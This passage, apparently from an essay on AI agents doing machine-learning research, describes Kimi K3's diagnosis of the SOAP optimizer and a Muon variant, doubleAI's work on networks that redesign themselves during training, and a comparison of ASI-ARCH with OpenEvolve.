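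One diagnosis in Prime Intellect's records did pass such a check. Kimi K3 was trying SOAP, an optimizer that regularly changes the coordinates in which it calculates its steps. The trial run ended with a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for the usual Muon recipe. Kimi K3 built a tiny problem with a known answer, on which SOAP also failed. The agent then found that each step was almost at right angles to the gradient, so training barely progressed. The cause was a running average of squared gradients that became misleading whenever the coordinates changed. Rebuilding the average after each change brought the loss down to 3.57. The diagnosis was right, but SOAP was still worse than Muon, so the agent rejected it.

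In another run, Kimi K3 tried a well-reasoned change to Muon that did not improve training. Muon's standard formula leaves the strengths it is meant to equalize between 0.68 and 1.13. Kimi K3 found a formula that brought them between 0.98 and 1.00 and expected training to improve, but the loss rose slightly, from 3.287 to 3.289. That difference could be chance, but GPT-5.6 Sol also tried two versions that equalize the strengths more exactly, and both did worse. More exact equality evidently does not help, so the usual explanation of Muon is incomplete.

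doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that relies on diagnosis even more. While a network is still training, the agent examines its internal state and works out what it is failing to learn. It can then change the data, the training objective, the way the weights update or the architecture itself. If this approach produces a better architecture, people who believe in insight will have at least as good a claim to the result as people who believe in trial and error.

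Campbell would still call an agent's proposal blind if the agent did not know beforehand whether it would work, but it is more useful to ask how much the agent's diagnoses improve the search. Xu and colleagues provide a first hint by comparing ASI-ARCH with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolutionary program, using the same language model and 120 attempts each. ASI-ARCH's best design reduced DeltaNet's loss by 6.4 per cent and OpenEvolve's by 0.9 per cent, but the two systems differ in many ways, including how often their code works. A cleaner experiment would give one copy of an agent its earlier explanations and another copy only the scores. Zoph and Le's controller learned from scores alone, and random search later did about as well as several of its successors.
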